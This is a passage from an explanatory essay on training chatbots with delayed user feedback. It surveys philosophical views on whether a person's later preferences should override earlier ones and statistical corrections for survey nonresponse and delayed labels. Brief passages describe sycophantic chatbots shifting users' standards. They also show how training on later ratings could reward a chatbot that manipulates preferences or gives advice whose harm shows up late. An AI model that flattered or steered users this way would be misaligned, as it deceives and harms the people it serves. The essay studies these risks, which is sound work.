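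Some of this may be ordinary learning. In the five-minute experiments, people found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, and those who had asked for a person found the person less supportive than expected. But that person was a stranger, so the comparison may understate how supportive friends are.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction among users of a sycophantic chatbot, but these users felt about as well understood by other people as users of a neutral chatbot did. The drop therefore looks more like a change in their standards than in how well understood they felt. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

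These experiments show that conversation can change what people want and perhaps how they judge. None of them trained a chatbot on people's later satisfaction, so they don't show that such training would teach a chatbot to cause these changes.

### Three safeguards

A developer could judge results by the standard the user had at the start. This protects Bob but not Charlie, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Charlie talks to a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects his initial preferences. Because he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Judging by the earlier standard doesn't even rule out influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into a life he comes to hate.

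Requiring approval by both standards is safer. The strictest version that Carroll and colleagues consider requires that, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. This again protects Bob, and it also stops the system from pushing Derek into poetry. But a good therapist may have to challenge Charlie in ways he objects to now and appreciates later, and this rule would forbid that. In some examples, including Bob's, the rule permits only inaction.

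The remaining safeguard is to look at how the change came about. A developer could trust a later rating if the user changed her mind through accurate information and her own reasoning, and discount it if the chatbot flattered or pressured her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on the work of Carroll and colleagues, proposing that a system should maximise a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change her. One limit applies to conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper values, and another to how strongly her final self would have preferred some readily available alternative. The second limit would not protect Bob, whose final self is delighted, so it has to be combined with others, such as limits on manipulation. The paper offers a mathematical sketch and does not test it on people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends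 the question from single users to populations whose values change over time.

A strict rule about how preferences change would wrongly discard some harmless satisfaction. The photography students who couldn't swap their pictures grew fonder of them without any new information or reasoning, and without realising why. But they did like the pictures, and nobody had manipulated them into it. Applying the same rule to disabled people would repeat the mistake that Barnes criticises.

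Developers also can't observe most of what changes a person between one survey and the next. They could estimate a chatbot's influence by giving a random group of users a version not trained on later ratings, then regularly asking all users what they want and how they would judge the same few described outcomes. If the two groups' answers diverged over time, the training would be the likely cause. Developers would still have to decide whether users had good reason to welcome the change, and whether to follow their new judgment instead of the old one.

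## Does the later self have authority over the earlier one?

Suppose a user changes her mind about a choice she remembers accurately, after allowing for luck and without pressure or flattery from a chatbot. Developers who train on hindsight labels follow her later judgment rather than the one she gave at the time, usually because she now knows more. That is a good reason if she has only learned something, but a much weaker one if her values have also changed.

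### The argument from better information

The case for deferring to the later self rests on three premises:

1. The later self knows everything relevant that the earlier self knew, and she has also seen the result.
2. When two people judge the same thing by the same standard and reason equally well, the one who knows more deserves more trust.
3. The earlier and later selves do judge the same thing by the same standard.

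If the later self remembers accurately, the first premise is nearly true, except that she has seen the result of only one option. The second premise resembles a principle that Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, calls Reflection for Beliefs. If you reasonably expect to hold a certain degree of belief later, and to be no worse informed then, you should hold it now. For example, if you know that tomorrow's test will leave you 90 percent sure that you have an allergy, you should be 90 percent sure today. Philosophers dispute the exact principle, but it is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and whether you have the allergy doesn't depend on when you ask.

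Harman also states a matching principle for wants, Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and be in no worse a position to judge. The principle holds only if wants, like beliefs, have a single aim that stays the same over time, so it depends on the third premise.

An accountant retrains as a teacher and three years later calls it a mistake. In one version, she has discovered that local teachers earn a third less than the brochure claimed. Her earlier self would have stayed in accountancy had she known this, so the later judgment corrects the earlier one by her earlier self's own standards. In another version, she knew the salary exactly but has come to care more about money and less about children. Had her earlier self been warned of this change, she might have thought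 it a pity and gone into teaching anyway.

One can separate the two cases by asking whether the earlier self would make the same choice if she knew everything the later self knows, including how she will change. Developers could approximate this test by telling new users what earlier users found out and then asking them which option they want.

### The Russian who expected to lose his ideals

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks her to revoke the document,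 which he does in middle age.

If surveyed at this point, the husband would say that the document was a mistake, and he would be sincere and well informed. But Parfit thinks his wife could plausibly regard herself as still bound by her promise. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. We make an exception for a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, because addiction clouds his judgment. The Russian's judgment is clear, so his wife can only say that she made her promise to the young man, and that the man now asking is in some sense someone else.

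Whether she is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit thinks what matters is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, and that these come in degrees. When they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, just as we divide English history into periods. Someone who thinks identity is all or nothing will reply that the woman has only ever had one husband and that he can release her. Parfit also admits that people could abuse this way of talking, as a man would if he robbed a bank this morning and blamed his past self.

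In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether a person should give equal weight to past, present and future desires. Suppose a man's strongest desire for fifty years is to help save Venice, and he makes regular payments to a fund. Then he loses interest, with only a few years left to live. If his desires count equally whenever he has them, and count for more the longer they last, it may be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never care about Venice again. Most people would find this hard to believe. But if his past desires count for nothing because he no longer has them, it is difficult to explain why his future desires should count before he has them.

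Equal weight seems even less plausible for values. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. On the equal-weight view, he should avoid signing petitions that might seriously embarrass his more conservative later self. Parfit objects that this treats the man's ideals as mere preferences. He argues that a person can't give the same weight to what he believes in and what he finds contemptible, so he has to act on the values he holds now.

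The young man should defer to his later self if he expects to grow wiser. But if he already thinks his later values will be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind. People can also become less wise. Parfit observes that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems.

Parfit's argument about values supports an adviser who goes by the values a user has when she asks and uses other people's hindsight to find out which option serves those values. It gives developers no reason to prefer the later self's values just because they came later.

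### Glad either way

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone choosing between a philosophy post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever she picks, she will come to prefer it. Suppose her later selves would score the two lives like this:

| | Life in Oxford | Life as a fiddler |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the later philosopher | 9 | 4 |
| Judged by the later fiddler | 4 | 9 |

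Suppose 1,000 people like her make this choice, and each compares the two lives ten years later. If 800 went to Oxford, 800 comparisons favour Oxford and 200 favour fiddling. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts Oxford ahead by log 4, or about 1.4 points. If 800 had gone to Sweden, fiddling would lead by the same amount. The reward model's scores therefore reflect only which career was more popular. A chatbot that persuaded most people to take either career would later receive labels confirming its advice. If the developer collects only people's ratings of the life they have, the two careers tie at an average of 9.

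Nobody in this example has lied, misremembered or been manipulated. Harman explains how people can reasonably be glad of a choice even if another would have been better. She accepts that "I'll be glad I did it" is often a good reason to do something. She once used it to choose working on her paper over going to a film. Someone might also use it to choose a job that leaves time for family over a better-paid one with 80-hour weeks.

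But a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can also correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had not waited. Harman thinks she should wait anyway, because her life would go much better. Once she is a mother, she may admit that waiting would have been better overall and still reasonably prefer a world with her child in it, because she loves the child. But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

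Harman's more controversial example is about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Years later, they are glad they did, because they love the person their child has become. Harman thinks they should have chosen the implant. That view depends on the assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but her argument about the fourteen-year-old doesn't.

If the girl waits, she will love a later child too, so the predictions on both sides cancel out, as in the career table. Harman argues that this doesn't explain what goes wrong in the girl's reasoning, because people who expect to be glad either way usually conclude that both options are reasonable, and having a baby at fourteen isn't.

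Comparing how glad someone would be of each choice can also favour the wrong one. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, and Mary knows that she shouldn't have one. Yet she would be intensely glad to have had the fifth child, and only mildly glad to have decided against it. If we surveyed women like Mary on how glad they were of their decision, their answers would favour having another baby.

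Harman still treats gladness as evidence, because people are usually glad of a choice when it was the better one. Gladness is not good evidence when it comes from misleading information, from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A satisfied television owner may have misleading information but is unlikely to have either of the other two problems.

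Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, considers how far this kind of attachment reaches into the past. He contrasts "all-in regret", the preference that something had gone differently, with affirmation, the preference that it had not. A young mother who affirms her child's existence must also affirm the decision to conceive, since the child depended on it. She can't regret that decision, but Wallace denies that this justifies it. He also denies that being unable to regret a decision justifies it in the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint.

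Wallace accepts that if the people we love would never have existed without some past atrocity, our love may commit us to affirming the atrocity. One could take this uncomfortable consequence as a reason to doubt his argument. A man who missed a flight that crashed because someone had stolen his passport can surely be glad to be alive without being glad about the theft.

Even if Wallace's argument fails, "Are you glad you did it?" is a poor question for producing training labels when a choice creates strong attachments. A better question is "What would you advise someone in your earlier position to do?" A woman who had a child at fourteen can advise another girl to wait without wishing her own child away, though she still has to guess what waiting would have been like.

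### Regret either way

Now suppose each later self rates her own life 4 and the other life 9. If 800 of the 1,000 people go to Oxford, the labels favour fiddling in Sweden. A chatbot trained on those labels recommends Sweden, most new users go there, and the next round of labels favours Oxford, so the chatbot's advice reverses each time the developer retrains it.

Bykvist describes a person who would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single. Marriage would make her a perfectionist about marriage, but she would have less demanding standards if she stayed single. She can't follow the advice to avoid whatever she will regret, because she would regret either choice.

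Bykvist's solution is to ignore how each self feels about the life she isn't living, and compare only how each feels about the life she has. He represents these attitudes with numbers, positive for liking a life and negative for disliking it. One of his grids fits the marriage example:

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged when married | −2 | 0 |
| Judged when single | 8 | 6 |

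Both selves would rather have the other life, but the married self dislikes her life (−2) and the single self likes hers (6). Bykvist compares these two values and concludes that single life is better for her. He doesn't subtract anything for regret, because the 6 already reflects how she feels about living with that regret.

In the career examples, this method produces a tie at 9 or at 4, which is more accurate than a ranking based on popularity. To use it, developers would ask people how they feel about the life they have rather than whether they wish they had chosen differently.

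The method's main difficulty is that it needs both selves to rate lives on a common scale. The married self's standards are higher, so her −2 and the single self's 6 might describe equally good lives, just as the hiker's two ratings of 7 described different states of health. The method can also overrule both selves when they agree. Suppose the married self rated her own life 0, or neutral, and single life −2, while the single self's scores stayed the same. Both would now prefer marriage, but Bykvist would still choose single life, because she would like it when she had it. Someone who thinks people's comparisons of lives deserve some weight will find this hard to accept.

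### When only experience can teach

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which she could not have known otherwise, and also changes her core preferences. Tasting durian for the first time, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, teaches people what the fruit is like without changing who they are. Becoming a parent typically does both. Before having a child, a woman can't tell how much she would value being a parent. Afterwards she can, but she judges by values she acquired by becoming one.

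Paul (2019) also imagines Dracula inviting someone to become a vampire. She could learn everything that humans know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. Even if every friend who had accepted gave the experience the highest rating, she would still have to decide whether a vampire's tastes should count in her choice.

Critics reply that people can know more about such experiences than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who helped care for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Other philosophers imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, although nobody can describe the experience. Looking would be reasonable, because a person can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Hindsight labels provide this kind of knowledge.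 Paul answers that a person who relies on such knowledge is no longer choosing according to what the experience would be like for her, and so is not choosing authentically.

Other people's ratings may also come from the wrong group. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out that you can infer your own chances from statistics only if you know you aren't an exception. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who gave birth without an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50 percent chance of finding childbirth miraculous.

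### Giving each self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. On his view, someone choosing between two lives should take a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves would value each.

Suppose that the woman choosing a career now gives Oxford 5 and fiddling 7, and that each later self would give her own life 9. If the present self has any weight at all, fiddling wins. The later ratings cancel out, and her original preference breaks the tie. But suppose the later fiddler would give her life only 8. If the present self has weight w and the later self has the rest, the values are:

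- Oxford: 5w + 9(1 − w)
- fiddling: 7w + 8(1 − w)

Fiddling now wins only if w is above one third. With w at 0.2, Oxford leads by 8.2 to 7.8, and with w at 0.5, fiddling leads by 7.5 to 7.0. A developer following this approach would keep both the immediate preference and the hindsight label but would have to choose the weights.

Paul raised two objections in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people with votes, whereas the woman wants to know whether she can make one of these lives her own. The second is that averaging, like Bykvist's method, requires a common scale. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match different selves' scales, but whether it works is an open question.

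L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have raised a related worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew has therefore used his averaging method to look for a better test than later approval.

### Could an ideal adviser compare the lives?

Railton's informed adviser seems to avoid these problems because he would know about every option. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that theories of this kind, called full-information accounts, are unworkable. To compare the philosopher's life with the fiddler's, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, which may require living both.

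If the adviser lives both lives one after the other, she brings memories of Oxford to Sweden and can't experience fiddling as someone who has never known another career would. She could forget each life before starting the next, but to compare them she would eventually have to remember both. Each life would also have given her different values, so she would end up with both rows of the career table and no obvious way to combine them into one verdict.

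Connie Rosati also argued against full-information accounts in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she held that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Becoming fully informed might change someone so much that her informed self's wishes would have no authority for her. For instance, a labourer's informed self might love proving difficult theorems, but that doesn't show the labourer should take up mathematics. Railton partly avoids this objection, because his adviser puts himself in the labourer's position. But the adviser still answers using values that the information may have changed.

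Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis on Rosati's argument, replies that those ideals are among her motives, so an account based on her motives can include them. This reply seems right for someone who already wants to change, but it doesn't help with the philosopher and the fiddler, whose values diverge only after the choice. Bykvist doubts that more information would make such selves agree, since what people want depends on their personalities as well as on the facts.

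A real later self has some advantages over the ideal adviser. She exists, she has lived one of the lives as an ordinary person would, and she bears the consequences of the choice. But she hasn't lived the other life, and all her attachments belong to the one she has lived. The adviser, if such a person is possible, would know both lives and advise the earlier self from that self's own position.

Developers could get a little closer to this ideal by asking people who have tried both careers, but they would need to interpret the answers carefully. Someone who takes up the fiddle after ten years in Oxford has a different experience from someone who started at twenty, and people often change careers because they disliked the first one.

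### Where the later view has the strongest claim

On Parfit's view, the later self deserves the most deference when she reports facts that matter to values both selves share. For Paul, the clearest case of this would be tasting durian, because the person who has tasted it knows more and still cares about the same things. Sobel's and Rosati's objections also have little force in this case, since a person can try two fruits without becoming someone else.

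Harman trusts later gladness when it doesn't depend on an attachment that the choice created. She also considers the stricter test of whether a person would prefer the same option whichever one she had taken. To pass it in the career example, both the philosopher and the fiddler would have to say that Oxford was better. None of Harman's cases contradicts this test, though she leaves open whether some reasonable aversion could make a person regret the right choice. Bykvist would not rely on such agreement and would give the later self most authority over how good her own life is to live.

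Wallace's account suggests that regret is often better evidence than a lack of regret, because attachment can keep people from regretting even a wrong decision. On Pettigrew's method, the later selves most easily outweigh the present self when its preference is slight.

A shopper's later opinion of her television has a strong claim to authority by most of these standards. The claim is weakest for decisions such as having a child, emigrating or changing careers, which are also the decisions for which people seem to need hindsight most. Other people's later reports can still help. The tenure study, for example, could reassure an anxious academic without changing her values. But if losing her post would also change what she cares about, those reports can't settle whether she should want to become that person.

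## Who answers a delayed survey, and how much can silence distort the labels?

Other people's later reports can guide a choice only if those people send them, and most people ignore surveys. If the ones who answer differ from the ones who don't, the results suffer from nonresponse bias. Delayed surveys are especially prone to it because of attrition, the loss of participants between a first measurement and a later one. In the months after a piece of advice, people change their email addresses, lose interest or delete the app. (Some answers are missing only because they are not due yet, which is a separate problem.)

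### Three ways of falling silent

A user may close a follow-up survey without answering it, leave the study by becoming unreachable, or leave the product by canceling her subscription. In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) complained that researchers testing online health programs tended to gloss over their dropouts, and urged them to study why people leave. *Attrition Revisited* explains why it matters whether people leave the program or the study. A program looks less effective than it could be when people stop using it, and researchers don't know what it did for people who stop filling in questionnaires.

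Someone who deletes a chatbot after bad advice can't answer a survey that appears only inside the chatbot, though she might have answered one sent by email. *Investigating When, Which, and Why Users Stop Using a Digital Health Intervention* describes a program with this flaw. Participants had to complete each online session before starting the next, so anyone who stopped using the program also dropped out of the study.

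### Three kinds of missing answer

Suppose a company asks users whether they regret a choice that its chatbot recommended. Statisticians would classify the missing answers by their cause:

1. **Unrelated to anything.** A server fault deletes half the replies at random. The company has fewer answers, but they are still representative.
2. **Explained by recorded traits.** Young users answer less often and regret more, but among users of the same age, regret makes no difference to answering. The company can correct for age. Statisticians confusingly call such data "missing at random".
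3. **Dependent on the missing answer itself.** Users of every age who regret the choice are too embarrassed to reply. The company's records don't reveal this.

The company usually can't tell from its data whether it faces the second problem or the third, because it would need the missing survey answers to distinguish them.

A short formula gives the size of the error. Let p be the probability that a person answers, and let y be 1 if she regrets the choice and 0 if she doesn't. In a large group, the average among those who answer is E[py]/E[p], where E means the average over everyone. Since E[py] equals E[p]E[y] plus the covariance of p and y,

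bias = Cov(p, y)/E[p]

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users regret the choice, and that 10 percent of the other 700 answer the survey.

| | 30% of the regretful answer | 5% of the regretful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with regret | 90 | 15 |
| Answers without regret | 70 | 70 |
| Average response probability | 0.16 | 0.085 |
| Covariance | 0.042 | −0.0105 |
| Bias | +26 points | −12 points |
| Measured regret | 56% | 18% |

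The true figure is 30 percent in both columns. The formula does not include the number of users, so surveying a million people would make the estimates more precise but no less biased. A low response rate causes no bias if regret and answering are unrelated, but it magnifies the bias from any relation between them.

### What the answers alone can establish

In the first column, the company knows that 90 people regret the choice and 70 don't, but it knows nothing about the other 840. If none of them regrets it, the true rate is 9 percent, and if all of them do, it is 93 percent. These bounds require no assumptions about nonrespondents, but they are usually too wide to be of much use, because the gap between them always equals the share of people who did not answer.

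A developer can narrow them by assuming something about how regret affects answering. The true odds of regret are the observed odds, 90 to 70, divided by how many times likelier the regretful are to answer:

| Regretful users' chance of answering, compared with others' | Implied true regret |
|---|---|
| Three times as high | 30% |
| Twice as high | 39% |
| The same | 56% |
| Half as high | 72% |
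| A third as high | 79% |

If the company assumes only that regret doesn't make people less likely to answer, it can conclude that the true rate lies between 9 and 56 percent. It needs evidence from outside the survey to support that assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, the true rate may lie outside the range.

### How many people answer?

Response rates vary widely. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up in the table below. It surveyed users of companion chatbots twice, about a year apart.

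| What researchers asked for | Requests or participants | Share with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of film ratings on MovieLens | 3,004,084 prompts | 1.2% |
| Second ratings of chatbot answers in BITE, after about two days | 182 conversations | 39% |
| Follow-up in the breakup trial, after a week | 254 people | 67% |
| Follow-up in the British advice trial, after two to three weeks | 2,302 people | about 95% |
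| Follow-up of companion users, after about a year | 1,182 people | 37% |

These percentages measure different things. MovieLens prompted the same members repeatedly. Although 98.8 percent of the prompts went unanswered, 3,200 of the 22,382 members who saw them, about one in seven, made at least one usable forecast. In BITE, the 111 missing second ratings were not all refusals, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked for a second rating only if a matching email arrived.

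The choice of denominator can also make a study's response rate look higher. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* got replies from 173 people about a month after the trial began. That is 68 percent of the original 254, close to the 67 percent who replied after a week. It is 85 percent of the 203 people the researchers contacted at that point, because they contacted only those who had finished the first day's surveys.

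In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6 percent of respondents reported following personal advice. Only 5 percent of people were missing, so their answers could only have moved the figure to somewhere between about 72 and 77 percent.

The breakup trial leaves far more room for error. Among those who replied after a week, distress had fallen for 85 percent of the chatbot group and 68 percent of the control group. If everyone missing from the chatbot group got no better and everyone missing from the control group improved, the chatbot group did worse by 23 percentage points. In the opposite case, it did better by 43. Neither extreme is likely. The two groups lost similar shares of people, but different kinds of people may have left each one. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) makes this point about companies' randomized product tests, where the groups are comparable at the start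 but the people who choose to answer may not be.

### Weighting the answers

Inverse-probability weighting counts each answer more than once to represent similar people who didn't answer. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 users have cancelled and 200 of them regret the choice, compared with 100 of the other 750. Those who cancelled answer 4 percent of the time and the rest 12 percent, but within each group, people who regret the choice are as likely to answer as those who don't. The company gets 10 answers from people who cancelled, 8 of them regretful, and 90 from the rest, 12 of them regretful, so the unweighted regret rate is 20 percent. If the company counts each answer from the first group 25 times (1/0.04) and each answer from the second 8.3 times (1/0.12), it recovers the correct rate of 30 percent.

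In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues adjusted for nonresponse to satisfaction surveys in a large recommender system at Google. Users answered only about 2 percent of the surveys, and response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher. The team trained a single neural network to predict both whether a user would answer and what the answer would be, and weighted each answer by the inverse of the predicted probability that the user would respond. Predictions improved for groups that rarely answer and got no worse for the others. In a live test, ranking with the new predictions reduced unsatisfying experiences overall, especially among users with low response rates. However, the team could check its predictions only against the answers of people who had responded.

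Like the correction for MovieLens ratings, the method assumes that people with the same recorded traits are equally likely to answer, whatever their answer would be. If, among users who cancelled, those who regretted it were half as likely to answer as those who were content, the weighted estimate in the example would be 27 percent. Christakopoulou and colleagues themselves argue that how much someone likes an item affects both whether she answers and what she says. Weighting can remove only the part of this effect that recorded traits capture.

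Large weights also make estimates unstable. With 10 answers from people who cancelled, one changed answer moves the result by 2.5 points. The Google team therefore capped the weights, which reduced random error but left some bias. When Chen and colleagues weighted MovieLens members' later ratings, 496 ratings gave only as much information as about 170 equally weighted ones.

Weighting can't correct for people who never answer, because they leave no answers to weight. MovieLens members almost never later rated the obscure films they had made forecasts about. Chen and colleagues therefore limited their main correction to films with at least 195 earlier ratings, which accounted for 16,490 of the 25,438 forecasts.

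### A year with AI companions

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how complicated attrition can be. They recruited American users of Character.AI, a platform where chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners or therapists. Between September 2024 and September 2025, 1,182 people filled in a ten-minute survey for $4. It asked about their well-being, how intensively they used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in the chatbots. About a year later, 439 of them completed a second survey for $10. It also asked how much time they spent with other people in person.

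Intensive users tended to stay intensive users. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being, even after accounting for their earlier well-being. Spending less time with other people statistically explained much of this link. But nobody was assigned to use the chatbots, and the second survey measured use, time with other people and well-being together, so unhappiness may also have led people to the chatbots.

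Of the 439 participants who came back, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Most of those who didn't come back couldn't be invited. Nearly 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which Zhang and colleagues had recruited and paid them. That left at most about 478 people to invite, and at least 92 percent of them took part.

Participants were more likely to return for the second survey if they had done many earlier tasks on Prolific, were single, or had low well-being at the start. They were less likely to return if they had used the chatbots intensively. The odds of returning were 37 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, and 27 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in initial well-being. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. Part of this drop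 comes from less contented people being more likely to return, so the full drop cannot be attributed to a year of chatbot use.

To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues used a selection model devised by the economist James Heckman. Such a model has one equation for who returns and another for the outcome, such as later chatbot use. In the first equation, everyone has a hidden score made up of recorded traits (z) and an unrecorded remainder, and people return if their score is above zero. The outcome also has an unrecorded remainder, with standard deviation σ. If the two remainders have a correlation of ρ, the outcomes of people who return differ from what their traits predict by an average of

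ρσ × φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the person's probability of returning. The ratio is 0.35 for someone with an 80 percent chance of returning and 1.75 for someone with a 10 percent chance. It is higher for the second person because someone who returns despite a low chance of returning probably had a strong unrecorded reason. With ρ at 0.3 and σ at 1, the correction subtracts about 0.1 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Zhang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.29 to 0.37 for the three measures of chatbot use, which suggests that people who returned unexpectedly also used chatbots more than their traits predicted.

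Unlike weighting, this correction can handle unrecorded reasons for silence, but it needs stronger assumptions. The two remainders must jointly follow a bell curve. In practice, the data should also include a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect the outcome. The number of earlier tasks on Prolific is the obvious candidate, but someone who fills in surveys all day may also see fewer people. Without a suitable variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve, which nobody can check for people who never came back. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't fully recover the missing information.

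### From those who answer to everyone else

A reward model trained on follow-up answers also scores conversations with people who never answer surveys. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are enthusiasts who prefer long, detailed advice, and the other 900 prefer short advice. If 40 percent of the enthusiasts and 2 percent of the rest answer, the developer gets 40 votes for long advice and 18 for short. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, long advice scores log(40/18), or 0.8 points, higher, and the trained chatbot gives long advice to everybody.

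Silence can change the ranking of different kinds of advice because it rarely raises every measured regret rate by the same amount. Suppose the company tests a worse chatbot on another 1,000 people, and 400 of them regret their choice. Those 400 are so fed up that only 10 percent of them answer the survey, the same rate as the other 600. Measured regret is then 40 percent, compared with 56 percent for the better chatbot in the earlier example, so the reward model learns to score the worse one higher.

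Counting silence as either a complaint or approval still distorts the labels. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers users who may copy a chatbot's answer if they like it. People often copy facts but seldom copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of users like an answer and that 30 percent of those would copy it. When a user doesn't copy it, the chance that she liked it is (0.6 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.3), or 51 percent. The method trains the reward model on this probability instead of counting the answer as disliked.

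Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. If 60 percent of users like an answer and 30 percent of those users copy it, the copying rate is 18 percent. The rate is the same if 30 percent like it and 60 percent of those copy it, so the copying rate alone doesn't show how many users liked the answer. Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding some of the labels in datasets where they already knew people's preferences. Real users may withhold feedback in ways that are harder to correct for.

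Nonresponse can bias the labels in either direction. Satisfied users were more likely to answer at Google, whereas people with lower well-being were more likely to return to the companion study. Developers will probably lose people who have left the product, and perhaps those whom bad advice has left too ill or too busy to answer. If unhappy users keep leaving, average satisfaction will rise from one survey to the next even if the product does not improve. Developers may also lose mildly pleased users, since Christakopoulou and colleagues observe that people tend to respond only when they feel strongly. Conversations can be missing too, as in BITE, which could not follow those on participants' phones.

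### Reaching the silent

One way to reduce the need for corrections is to choose at random whom to survey, instead of waiting for volunteers to click a button. This makes the people who receive the survey representative, but not those who answer it. Google's recommender showed its surveys uniformly to all users, and satisfied users were still more likely to respond.

Payment helps get answers, though the breakup trial lost a third of its paid participants within a week. Paid panels also attract people who answer surveys regularly and may not resemble ordinary users. A developer can learn more about the people who don't answer by varying the payment at random. Suppose 16 percent of users answer when offered $2, and 56 percent of them report regret, while 50 percent answer when offered $20, and 38 percent of them report regret. The extra people who answered for $20 evidently had less regret,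 and those who still didn't answer may have less too. Randomly varying the payment also suits Heckman's correction, because the amount affects who answers but shouldn't affect whether they regret a choice they have already made.

The most informative remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the users who did not answer. In the original example, 840 of the 1,000 users did not answer, and 210 of these regret the choice. The company picks 84 of the 840 at random and tries much harder to reach them, with telephone calls, letters and higher payment. If all 84 answer, about 21 will report regret. Each of the 84 represents ten users who did not answer, so the 21 reports represent 210 users. Adding the 90 who reported regret in the first survey gives 300 out of 1,000, which is the correct 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

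Some of the 84 will probably refuse. If 63 answer and 16 of them report regret, the company can again calculate the extremes by assuming that none or all of the missing 21 feel regret. The true rate then lies between 25 and 46 percent, before allowing for sampling error. This range is a quarter as wide as the original 9 to 93 percent, and the company has to follow up with only a tenth of the silent users to get it.

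Zhang and colleagues followed Prolific's anonymity rules and collected no identifying information, so they could not have telephoned the people who left the platform. A company that plans to follow up with users who don't respond has to ask for contact details and permission when it gives the advice, and the people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

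## How can a system learn from labels that arrive late?

Someone who would happily answer any survey still can't report a regret that she doesn't feel yet. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people to join a gym, and some of them will eventually wish they hadn't. The delay costs the developer in four ways:

1. Users who will regret joining look satisfied until they say otherwise.
2. By then, so much else has happened to them that it is hard to trace the regret to one answer.
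3. Meanwhile, the chatbot goes on giving the same advice.
4. When the labels arrive, they describe an old version of the chatbot, and perhaps old gym prices.

### Satisfied, or not regretful yet?

Advertisers faced the first problem early because people may buy something up to a month after seeing an ad. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a model of the delay to the usual model of who will buy. Together they estimate whether someone who hasn't bought is a real "no" or whether it is too early to tell. Applied to regret, the formula is

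chance of having reported regret by time t = p × (1 − exp(−t/m))

where p is the chance of ever reporting it and m is the mean delay. Suppose 30 percent of the gym's new members will eventually regret joining, with a mean delay of 14 days. After 7 days, 1 − exp(−7/14) is 0.39, so only about 12 percent have said so.

| Days since the advice | Have reported regret | Chance that a silent user will report it later |
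|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12% | 21% |
| 14 | 19% | 14% |
| 28 | 26% | 5% |
| 56 | 29% | 1% |

A developer who counts silence as satisfaction will overrate anything new. Suppose one version of the chatbot came out eight weeks ago and another last week, and both give equally good advice. The older version will have a reported regret rate of 29 percent and the newer one 12 percent. The developer will also overrate advice that takes a long time to go wrong. If the mean delay were 60 days instead of 14, only 3 percent of users would have reported regret after a week, so training would favor advice whose harm appears later.

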